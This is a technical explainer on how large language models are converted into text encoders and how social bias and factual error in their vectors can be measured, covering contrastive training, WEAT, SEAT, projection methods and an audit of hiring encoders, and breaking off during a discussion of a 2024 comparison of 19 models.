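# Social bias and factual error in text encoders built from large language models

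## How a language model becomes a text encoder, and what it could pass on

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a text embedding or vector, so that a computer can compare texts by how close their vectors are. Search engines use text encoders to find documents, online shops use them to suggest products, and chatbots use them to look up information before answering. For several years, most text encoders were based on BERT, a fairly small language model released by Google in 2018 that represents text but does not generate it. Many of the strongest encoders now start from a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, which developers retrain to produce useful vectors. The result is called an LLM-based encoder, and the original model is its base model.

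Large language models reproduce social stereotypes and state falsehoods fluently. Researchers who build encoders from them often warn, usually in a short closing passage on ethics, that the encoder may inherit both faults and even make them worse. Whether they are right depends on what the model retains through retraining and what the retraining adds. It is also unclear what it would mean for an encoder to inherit falsehoods, because an encoder makes no statements that could be false.

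### Text as vectors

An encoder gives every text a vector of the same length, whether the text is a word or a page. The vectors of Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 have 768 numbers, and those of Microsoft's largest Harrier encoder have 5,376. Nobody can read a meaning off any one of these numbers. The information lies in the direction of the whole vector, and the usual closeness score, cosine similarity, compares directions:

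cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The highest possible score is 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, score 0.

In retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents, an operator encodes the whole collection in advance and stores the vectors. The system then encodes each incoming query and returns the few documents whose vectors score highest against it. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the list stops after ten entries, a document scoring 0.801 may appear while one scoring 0.800 is left out. Slight differences in the vectors can therefore matter a good deal if they consistently affect the same kind of text.

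In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the encoder fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer, so an error in the ranking can cause an error in the answer. Recommendation systems similarly encode descriptions of products, films or jobs, along with text about the user, such as a purchase history or a CV, and suggest the items whose encodings are nearest to the user's.

Developers compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages scores across many tasks. Its original English version has 56 datasets covering seven types of task, including retrieval, classification and clustering. *MMTEB*, the multilingual expansion, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

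### From writing text to producing vectors

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At every layer, the model holds a hidden state for each token, a vector often containing several thousand numbers. Causal attention, which makes next-token prediction possible, lets a token's hidden state draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. To generate text, the model uses a final output layer to convert the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. An encoder built from the model skips that layer and keeps the hidden state.

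Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders*. They place an instruction before the text, append an end-of-sequence token, run the whole string through the model, and take the final hidden state at that last token as the text's vector. This method, called last-token pooling, uses the last token because causal attention gives no earlier position access to the complete text. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes the same design, and Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1*, a family of encoders in three sizes, also uses it.

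The instruction specifies which kind of similarity the user wants. Two questions about the same illness might count as close for a task that groups texts by topic, but far apart for one that looks for duplicate questions. One encoder can serve both tasks if the instruction changes. Some developers use simpler instructions. NVIDIA, for example, has users of its 8-billion-parameter Nemotron encoder put only the word "query" or "passage" in front of the text.

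A language model without further training gives poor vectors this way. Su, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction*, suggest this is because the end token serves only as a delimiter in ordinary pretraining, so the model has had no reason to gather a text's meaning there. They add a stage before the usual training in which the model has to write out a matching document from only the vector of a query, and then a matching query from only the vector of a document. For an encoder made from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the MTEB average from 64.06 to 65.30. Extending the usual training did not help in a test on a smaller model and a subset of the benchmark, where going from 1,000 to 3,000 steps lowered the score slightly, from 63.95 to 63.74.

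*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from Google's Gemma 4, removes the causal restriction so that every token can draw on every other, and averages the hidden states of all tokens (mean pooling). Both designs remain in use. When Lin and colleagues removed the causal restriction from their own encoder, its score on part of MTEB fell from 71.50 to between 70.83 and 71.08, depending on how they pooled.

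Recipes also differ in how much they change the original model, which affects what it could pass on. For the contrastive stage described below, both Lin's group and Su's used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Lin's group trained on about 1.5 million examples. Training this light keeps nearly everything that pretraining put into the weights, although the added weights may change how much of it reaches the vector. At the other extreme, EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained further on about 2.9 trillion tokens. The argument that an encoder must resemble its base model is therefore much stronger for the LoRA-trained encoders than for EmbeddingGemma 2.

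### The training loss

Nearly all recipes include a stage of contrastive training. Each example is a triplet of a query, a matching text and a non-matching text. Training moves the vectors of the query and its match closer together and pushes the non-match's vector away. Developers usually add many more non-matches by reusing the texts paired with other queries in the same training batch. They also look for "hard" non-matches, which are easily mistaken for a match.

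The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, goes by the name InfoNCE. For a query q with match m and non-matches n, it is:

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(q, m)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, m)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, n)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the non-matches. The fraction in square brackets is the true match's share of the total, so it behaves like a probability. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect that share. Lin's group and Su's group both set τ to 0.05.

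Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and a single non-match has a cosine of 0.7. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 turns these into 16 and 14. The match then gets a probability of exp(16) / (exp(16) + exp(14)), or about 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the two cosines were swapped, the probability would be about 0.12 and the loss about 2.13, so the training step would change the weights much more. With a temperature of 1, the original cosines would give the match a probability of only 0.52. Adding non-matches also lowers the probability. With ten of them at 0.7 and a temperature of 0.05, it would be about 0.42.

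This formula contains only cosines, the temperature, and a label for which text is the match, so it has no term for whether a text is true. The makers of the dataset decide what counts as a match, such as a passage that answers a question or a second question with the same meaning. If a dataset pairs the query "capital of Australia" with a web page that names Sydney, the loss falls as those two vectors approach each other, just as it would for a page that names Canberra. A careful dataset would not necessarily help, because passages that refute a claim and passages that support it are both proper matches for someone who wants to check it.

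No term in the training loss refers to social groups. If two CVs are identical except for the name at the top, the loss doesn't require their vectors to agree or to differ. Their positions depend on what the base model already associated with the names and on patterns in the training pairs. If the queries about nurses in those pairs mostly match texts about women, gender is a useful cue for lowering the loss, and training will tend to strengthen it. In a dataset where such cues mislead, the same loss would tend to weaken them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether conversion adds or removes bias, because they can't work it out from the formula.

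### Social bias, inheritance and amplification

An encoder is socially biased if it systematically represents or ranks texts differently according to social group rather than relevance. For example, a search for an accountant should not favour one of two equally qualified people because of a first name. Many differences that follow a group are appropriate, however, such as when a search for the history of women's football favours texts about women.

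An encoder inherits a property when that property comes from its base model. Finding the same sort of bias in both the encoder and the base model does not establish inheritance, because the encoder could have learned the bias from its training pairs or from a teacher model, if the developers used one. For most of its training, EmbeddingGemma 2 learned to reproduce the vectors of a larger Google encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, so a stereotype in its output might come from the weights of its base model, Gemma 4, from the teacher's vectors or from the training pairs. To show inheritance, a researcher has to test the base model as well as the encoder. Ideally, the researcher would also convert several base models into encoders with the same data and check whether the differences between them persist.

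Amplification is an increase in measured bias relative to a stated baseline, and the word has no definite meaning without one. For example, an encoder might put the man first in 60% of comparisons between equally suitable men and women. If the base model preferred the man 65% of the time on a comparable test, conversion has reduced the bias. If the training pairs favoured men 55% of the time, the same encoder has amplified the bias in its data. A third baseline is the complete system without the encoder, such as a chatbot that answers without looking anything up. A warning that encoders "amplify" bias could refer to any of these baselines, and evidence for amplification relative to one is not evidence for the others.

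Comparing a model's bias before and after conversion is also difficult in practice. Researchers generally test a chatbot for bias by asking it questions and counting its answers, but an encoder outputs only vectors. Tests for bias in vectors exist, but the comparison needs a test that makes sense for both the language model and the encoder made from it.

### What "hallucination" can mean for a model that writes nothing

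Hallucination ordinarily means a fault in generated text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), defines it formally in terms of a set of acceptable responses to each query. A model hallucinates when it generates a response outside that set. The responses in the set are strings of characters, whereas an encoder outputs a vector with several hundred or several thousand dimensions, so the definition does not apply to encoders. A vector can summarize a text poorly, but it does not make factual claims, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

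If the warning is to mean anything for encoders, then, "hallucination" needs a translation, and there are at least three candidates.

One problem a base model could pass on is **false or missing knowledge in the weights**. A good encoder should place the query "city where Australia's parliament sits" near a page about Canberra, even if the two share hardly any words. To do that, it needs to have the fact that the parliament is in Canberra stored in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge. If the base model never learned this fact, or learned a wrong one, the query's vector will end up near the wrong pages. Converting the model into an encoder could also damage knowledge that the base model did have, and there is some evidence that it does.

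Strictly speaking, this may not be hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination, which is output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, from factuality, which is correctness about the world. In its example, a user asks in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and a model with training data up to September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it is consistent with everything the model had access to, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. By that standard, an encoder that has faithfully absorbed a common misconception has a factual error, not a hallucination, and "factual error" is the better term for most of what follows.

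A different problem is **failure to rank true text above false text**. The sentences "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are both relevant to the query "capital of Australia". If the one about Sydney scores higher, a RAG system may pass it to the language model as evidence. A person or another program wrote the false sentence, not the encoder. Accurate knowledge in the weights might improve the ranking but does not guarantee that it is correct, because contrastive training trains the encoder to match queries with relevant text, not to check whether that text is true.

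The remaining candidate is **machine-written error**, which is hallucination in the ordinary sense, produced by another model and passed on by the encoder. In some search systems, a language model expands or rewrites the user's query before the encoder processes it, and the encoder then includes anything made up in the vector. Hallucinations can also enter earlier, through training data. Microsoft used GPT-5 to generate multilingual text pairs for Harrier, and used LLMs to filter noisy data and supply training signals. Any false statements in those pairs did not come from Harrier's base model, so it would be wrong to call them inherited.

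### Where the warning comes from

Lin and colleagues give the clearest recent statement of the warning in their May 2026 paper, which introduced a training method named EPIC. In their remarks on ethics, they write that the method "may inherit and potentially amplify social biases" as well as the hallucination problems of LLMs, citing one paper for bias and one for hallucination. Their own experiments measure MTEB performance and the amount of computation required, so any empirical support for the warning must come from those two papers.

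For social bias they cite *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024), which tested 12 generative models from the Llama 2, OPT, MPT and Falcon families on 2,016 multiple-choice questions about gender. A typical question describes a man and a woman who arrive late for a board meeting, then asks which of them was the secretary. Unless the text supplies more information, the right choice is that there is not enough information to answer. The bias score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On questions that the text does answer, switching among nine prompt formats moved one Llama 2 model's score by 34 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The ranking of models by bias also changed with the format.

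The 12 included no text encoders and none of the three base models that Lin and colleagues converted. The result still matters for claims of inheritance, though it does not support the warning. If a base model's measured bias can change that much with the wording of the question, the encoder has no single figure to inherit, and a fair comparison will have to vary the wording for both the base model and the encoder.

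For hallucination, Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark by Bang and colleagues that covers 13 generative models. Lin and colleagues turned two of those models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, into encoders, and a third is the next release of the Mistral model they used. On 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the Qwen model was wrong on 85% of the questions it tried to answer, and the newer Mistral on 81%. The Llama model was wrong on 48%, but it declined to answer 83% of the time.

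The base-model half of a before-and-after comparison already exists. The encoder half would be harder to produce, because an encoder can neither answer a question nor decline to. But a researcher could test whether the encoder ranks the right answer above wrong ones, and give the base model the same test. Both citations establish that generative models have these faults, which few people would dispute, so the sentence in the EPIC paper is a reasonable caution rather than a finding about encoders.

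Su and colleagues had given a similar warning in September 2025, but they locate the source of bias in the training data, while Lin and colleagues point to the language model. They say such biases "can be amplified during the representation learning process", especially in specialised or underrepresented domains, but do not name a baseline. They are more careful about hallucination, confining the risk to cases where someone uses the model to generate text. This is sensible, since their extra training stage has the model write whole documents from a vector, and a model that keeps its output layer can still write and make things up. Their warning about hallucination therefore does not apply to an encoder that only produces vectors.

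### The encoders in use in late 2026

LLM-based encoders hold the top positions among text encoders, and the leader changes every few months. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports first place on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard on October 21, 2025. By spring 2026, Microsoft's 27-billion-parameter Harrier had overtaken it with an average of 74.3 over 131 tasks, two points above the previous best. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* ranks an encoder made from Google's Gemma 3 second and the Nemotron model third. Most recently, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports the best results on RTEB, a retrieval-only benchmark, as of November 30, 2026.

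Developers of these encoders compete on scores for usefulness. Microsoft's model card for *harrier-oss-v1-0.6b* gives average MTEB scores for the three Harrier sizes. NVIDIA reports retrieval benchmarks on its card and refers readers to a separate "subcard" for bias. Schechter Vera and colleagues list MTEB's ten types of task, which include retrieval, reranking, classification, summarisation and matching translated sentences. Neither social bias nor factual accuracy is among them, so a developer can reach the top of the MTEB rankings without having measured either.

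## Measuring social bias in a vector space

Researchers began testing vectors for social bias in 2016, well before anyone made encoders from large language models. The usual vectors then were word embeddings, from methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. Later tests apply the same ideas to sentences and whole documents. Nearly all of these tests compare cosines, so their results depend heavily on which texts the tester chooses. Results from different models are also hard to compare, because a cosine of 0.7 usually doesn't mean the same thing in two models.

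### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and *Science* published the paper in April 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how fast they sort words. WEAT takes four lists of words. Two are target lists, X and Y, such as male and female names. The other two are attribute lists, A and B, such as words about careers and words about family. The association of a single target word w is:

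s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The main output is an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

An effect size of 0 means that the two target lists have the same average association, and the maximum is 2.

Suppose X contains "engineer" and "scientist", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", and the attribute lists are male words and female words. If "engineer" has a mean cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female words, its association is +0.10. Suppose the associations of the other words are +0.04 for "scientist", −0.02 for "librarian" and −0.12 for "nurse". The average association is then +0.07 for X and −0.07 for Y. Dividing the difference, 0.14, by the standard deviation of all four associations, 0.081, gives an effect size of about 1.7.

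WEAT also gives a p-value. The tester reassigns the target words to the two lists in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original one. Four words allow only six arrangements, and only the original has a gap that large, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. An effect size near the maximum can therefore be statistically insignificant. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also makes this point. The effect size also does not measure the scale of the differences, and would still be 1.7 if all four associations were a tenth as large.

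In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan and her co-authors found that male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. People taking the psychological test showed an effect of 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. Across 50 occupations, the association of the job title with female words in the same vectors correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women. A WEAT score cannot distinguish prejudice from an accurate record of who does which job. The distinction may matter little for a system that ranks job applicants, since a woman should not rank lower as an engineer just because most engineers are men.

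WEAT only finds biases that the tester thought to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who never thinks of caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. WEAT scores may also be too high, since *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

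### Projection onto a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a single direction in the vector space that represents gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as the gender direction, g.

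To measure bias, the tester supplies a list of words that ought to be neutral, and calculates how far they lean along g on average:

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over the neutral words

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, a word with any lean counts in full. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this for settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. At c = 1, the measure is the average size of the lean, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

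Whether 0.08 is large depends on the number of dimensions. Those vectors have 300, and two random directions in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. In the 5,376 dimensions of Microsoft's largest Harrier encoder, the figure would be about 0.01. The 0.08 average also does not show which way each word leans, or whether a few words lean strongly or many lean slightly.

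It also misses indirect bias. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of the three words refers to gender. The researchers devised a second measure for such cases. It removes the gender direction from both vectors and calculates what share of their similarity disappears, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball".

Both measures assume that gender occupies one direction, or at most a few. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, identify this as the premise of the whole family of methods. The assumption is less safe for models whose vectors depend on context. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found two gender components in ELMo, an early model of this kind. One followed the gender of the people in the sentence, and the other followed the gender associated with the occupation.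 *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found one dominant direction in each of four large language models, but only after averaging vectors over 6,000 contexts, which may have removed the influence of any one sentence. An encoder in use represents a single text, so its vector keeps that influence.

### From words to sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang et al., 2019) extended WEAT to sentence encoders. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates, producing sentences such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. Sentences can also test stereotypes that single words cannot express. One test placed men's and women's names before "is an engineer with superior technical skills" and compared how close the resulting sentences were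 to sentences calling the engineer likable. Psychologists had found that people like successful women less in jobs they think of as male.

May and colleagues tested seven encoders, ranging from simple averages of GloVe vectors to BERT and the first GPT. For GPT they used the hidden state of the last token, as many makers of LLM-based encoders do now, but they did not retrain the model. On names and careers, the averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.74, GPT 0.35 and BERT 0.08, and the last two were not significant. They warn against reading the smaller effects as progress, because SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence", and a different set of words or sentences might have revealed bias.

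Some of the results also made little sense. A test of whether male terms are closer to mathematics and female terms to the arts should roughly agree with the same test using science instead of mathematics, but the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT. May's group suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of closeness in these models. Cosine similarity should be less of a concern for current encoders, because contrastive training works directly on cosines and BERT and GPT had no such training. The concern about templates still applies in full, because few real queries or CVs resemble "This is Katie."

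SEAT is also hard to use for judging whether debiasing has worked. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), the original BERT showed significant bias on most of the SEAT tests, while a debiased BERT showed no significant bias on four of six. The paper concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT. The results could equally mean that the debiasing worked, and SEAT cannot rule this in or out because it cannot establish the absence of bias.

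### Stereotyped sentences and real biographies

Two datasets designed for other purposes allow tests on more natural text. StereoSet is a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences about professions, race, gender and religion, each with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. Bias-in-Bios is a set of real biographies labelled by profession and gender, first used to study classifiers that guess a person's occupation. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) adapted both datasets for use with cosine similarity in an audit of encoders for job recommendation.

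For StereoSet, the encoder embeds the incomplete sentence and each completion. The score is the sentence's average cosine similarity to the stereotypical completions minus its average similarity to the anti-stereotypical ones, so a positive score means the stereotypical completions are closer to the sentence. The score also reflects other differences between completions, since one may use a more common word or a word closer to the sentence's topic.

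For Bias-in-Bios, the tester pairs every man's biography with every woman's biography in the same profession and averages the cosines. A higher score is supposed to mean less bias, because the encoder represents men and women in the same job more alike. But without the average for same-sex pairs, the score can't show whether the encoder separates the sexes. Suppose the score for nurses is 0.60. If the average cosine is also 0.60 among the men and among the women, the encoder has not separated the sexes, but if it is 0.80 within each sex, the encoder has separated them clearly.

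### An audit of six encoders for hiring

Yadav works at Randstad, a staffing company, but the audit used public data and none of the company's own models. The audit covered LaBSE, the multilingual E5-Base encoder, and four retrained versions of E5 in two sizes. All six are smaller models of the BERT type rather than LLM-based encoders, so the results illustrate how to measure bias but cannot show what bias a large language model passes on to an encoder built from it.

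Two of the retrained versions had learned by binary classification, which teaches an encoder to separate relevant text pairs from irrelevant ones. The other two had learned by knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The experiment tested whether either method changed the bias.

A first analysis of the biographies pooled all the cosines between men's and women's biographies, up to about 290 million in the largest profession, and compared two models with a test that assumes independent observations. The difference in average cosine was only 0.0046, yet the p-value was practically zero. This p-value was misleading because the pairs were not independent. A thousand men and a thousand women form a million pairs from only 2,000 biographies, so each biography appears in a thousand pairs, and an unusual one affects them all. Treating the pairs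 as separate evidence makes the sample seem far larger than it is, so almost any difference looks significant.

Yadav therefore took the profession as the unit. Each encoder gets one score for each of the 28 professions, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two encoders profession by profession, using the direction of each difference and its rank by size. The corrected results, with every retrained model compared with E5-Base, were:

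| Encoder | Mean score | Change from E5-Base | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | – |
| E5-Base, binary classification | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.218 |
| E5-Base, distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| E5-Large, binary classification | 0.719 | −0.057 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| E5-Large, distillation | 0.585 | −0.191 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

For both distilled models, the score fell in all 28 professions, which gives the lowest p-value possible with that number. Binary classification had no detectable effect on the base-size model. The larger model trained that way scored significantly lower, but the audit had no untouched E5-Large to compare it with, so the drop may be due to its size. The same problem affects the larger distilled model. The fair comparison is between the two versions of E5-Base, where distillation looks much worse than binary classification.

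Yadav suggests that distillation makes the student copy subtle demographic patterns from its teacher. This explanation doesn't fit the set-up well, because the teacher of the distilled E5-Base was E5-Base itself, and a perfect copy would have kept the same score. A simpler explanation may be that the general level of the cosines drifted, which would also shift the Bias-in-Bios score. MarginMSE, the paper's example of a distillation loss, doesn't penalize such drift because it trains the student to match the difference between two of the teacher's scores.

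### Why raw cosines differ between model families

LaBSE, the audit's sixth encoder, scored 0.383 on the biographies, about half E5-Base's score. Yadav does not conclude from this that LaBSE is by far the most biased of the six, because cosines from LaBSE and the E5 models differ for reasons unrelated to gender. On this test, LaBSE's typically lie between 0.35 and 0.45 and E5's between 0.58 and 0.78. The cause is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in one region of the space. When all the vectors point roughly the same way, even unrelated texts have a high cosine.

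If two texts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their cosine is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. Adding a shared component, (0, 0, 2), to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8, although the difference between the texts has not changed. If the original cosine had been 0.5, the new one would be 0.9. The shared component therefore shrinks the gap between the two cosines from 0.5 to 0.1, but it does not change their order, so a search engine would return the same results. Neither cosines nor the gaps between them can be compared between model families without some correction. WEAT's effect size is less affected, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage in this example.

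One correction is to re-centre the space by subtracting the average vector from every vector. When Yadav tried this, and also when removing the directions of greatest variation, the difference between the distilled models and E5-Base was unstable and sometimes reversed. The fall of 0.177 may therefore reflect a general spreading of the vectors, in which two men's biographies moved apart as much as a man's and a woman's did. The audit does not treat it as conclusive evidence of more bias.

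The audit instead relies on agreement with StereoSet to argue that distillation increased bias. Both distilled models leaned towards stereotypes about professions, by 0.0129 (p = 0.0004) for the smaller and 0.0066 (p = 0.016) for the larger. This is weak support, because the p-values test each score against zero rather than against E5-Base, and the audit made 24 such tests without correcting for their number. With a standard correction, only the smaller model's result would remain significant. On race, the smaller distilled model showed almost no lean (−0.0004), while the original E5-Base leaned significantly towards stereotypes (0.0094). The StereoSet scores also have the problem shown in the example above, since a change in the shared component changes the gap between two cosines. The audit establishes that distillation reshaped the vectors, but not whether it made them more biased.

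### Do the scores predict bias in use?

A low bias score matters mainly if it means that a system built on the vectors will treat people more equally. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds for word embeddings. They raised and lowered the bias in the vectors, either by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. Each time, they measured WEAT, trained a system on the vectors, and measured the gap in its performance between groups. The tasks were working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

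Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in all conditions. WEAT had a moderate relationship with bias in the pronoun task for word2vec, but none for fastText, a similar method that builds word vectors from fragments of words. For Spanish hate speech, there was no overall positive relationship. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for describing bias in human writing, but not for measuring bias in models.

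The best reply is that they compared different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, note that one of the standard WEAT lists concerns mathematics and the arts, whereas the pronoun task concerns occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, taking the WEAT words from the task. The correlation with bias in the pronoun task was then between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and no correlation exceeded 0.33.

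This supports using WEAT for some purposes, but the high figures probably overstate how well it works. Katô and Miyao raised and lowered the bias using expanded versions of the same word lists, so they moved the vectors of the words that both measures depend on. Encoders that differ for ordinary reasons might show a weaker relationship. Vectors with a WEAT score of zero still left a performance gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task.

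Studies of language models have found similar results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five models to predict occupations from Bias-in-Bios and found that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the resulting bias, while other measures correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task when calculated on the task's own data, and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when calculated on a different dataset.

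A recent test of chat models found a similar gap between what a model associates with a name and the decisions it makes. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, then to score otherwise identical applicants with different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash's estimated probability of high status was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its applicant scores barely changed with the surname. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

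Encoders may differ from chat models in how directly a stereotype affects the output. A chat model can represent a stereotype without using it in its answer, and a classifier trained on vectors can learn to ignore part of them. A simple search system, however, ranks documents directly by cosine similarity. A test with real queries and documents therefore comes close to measuring the outcome itself, while a test on names and career words is still indirect.

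### Counting who appears in the results

Rank-based measures are more direct. The tester supplies a query and a set of equally relevant documents that differ by social group, then counts how many from each group reach the top of the list. Bolukbasi's group describe a hypothetical university directory with 127 computer science students' pages that are identical except for the names. If the vectors place computing terms closer to male names than to female names, a search for a computer science student will rank John's page above Mary's.

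Suppose there are 100 such pages, half for men and half for women, and the search returns ten. If every man's page scores 0.001 higher than every woman's, all ten results are men's pages. That gap is far smaller than any of the significant StereoSet scores in the Randstad audit. But a gap of 0.05 would not change the top ten if the ten best-qualified people scored 0.2 above everyone else. The effect of a bias in the vectors on the results therefore depends on both its size and how close the documents' scores are. Yadav's audit did not measure rankings but gives this as the next step.

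A simple count ignores rank, so five women in the last five places count the same as five in the first five. Other measures give more weight to higher ranks, and research on RAG uses its own rank-based formula. All these measures depend on the query, the collection and the length of the list, and someone has to label each document by group and judge its relevance. Without relevance judgements, an unequal list is weak evidence of bias, because the more relevant documents may have come from one group.

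## Does conversion to an encoder add or remove social bias?

Researchers can apply the vector-based measures to a base model, read at its last token, and to the encoder made from it. The difference between the two scores is hard to attribute to a change in bias, because conversion also makes the vectors much better at representing everything else. A vector that barely encodes gender can't encode gender stereotypes either, so a higher score after conversion could mean that training added a stereotype, or that it made one already in the base model easier to detect.

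### What a paired test would need

A fair test compares the encoder with the exact version of the model that the developers converted. Most language models come in a pretrained version and a post-trained version, which has also been taught to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Two of the models that Lin and colleagues converted were post-trained. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training can change both the size and the direction of measured bias. For example, Wang et al. (2026) found that instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in models that had only been pretrained. A researcher who compared an encoder with the wrong version would therefore attribute the effects of post-training to conversion.

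The mismatch may matter less for some kinds of bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) covered more than 780 saved versions of language models, including models trained on 25 mixes of pretraining data. Biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level then stayed stable through post-training, though some types shifted slightly. The two papers may give such different impressions because decisions about job applicants depend on how a model uses an association as well as on how strong the association is.

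The researcher should then test both models on the same texts, in several wordings, with the same instructions and pooling, and report results with and without re-centring. In Yadav's audit, re-centring alone made the effect of distillation unstable. That audit is the closest published work to a paired test, but it covered no LLM-based encoders.

A researcher could control for the quality of the vectors by also testing harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Suppose a base model has an effect size of 0.4 on flowers and insects and 0.2 on gender and careers, and the encoder made from it has effect sizes of 1.2 and 0.6. Both have tripled, so the encoder probably just represents associations of all kinds more clearly. If the gender score had risen to 1.2 and the flower score only to 0.6, the case that conversion amplified gender bias would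 be much stronger.

Showing that encoders inherit bias from their base models requires more than one base model. Suppose model A scores 1.2 on a bias test and model B scores 0.4, and a researcher converts both with the same data. If the encoders score 1.1 and 0.5, they have kept most of the difference between their base models, which is good evidence of inheritance. If both encoders score 0.8, the training data probably matters more. Converting one base model with several datasets would test how much the training data affects the score.

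No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all this for an LLM-based encoder, or even compared its bias before and after conversion. The existing evidence comes from comparisons of unrelated models, studies of base models alone, and studies of other kinds of retraining.

### Uriot's comparison of 19 models

The early systematic comparison is Uriot's (2024) *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, which tests whether encoders with better MTEB scores are more biased. The paper counts 14 specialised encoders and five LLMs (Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). One of the 14, XLM-RoBERTa-base, is a BERT-type language model without contrastive training, and the only one without an MTEB score, so a fairer count is 13 encoders and six raw language models. Only one of the 13, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, is based on a decoder-only language model, so the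 study's results apply more to contrastive encoders in general than to LLM-based ones.
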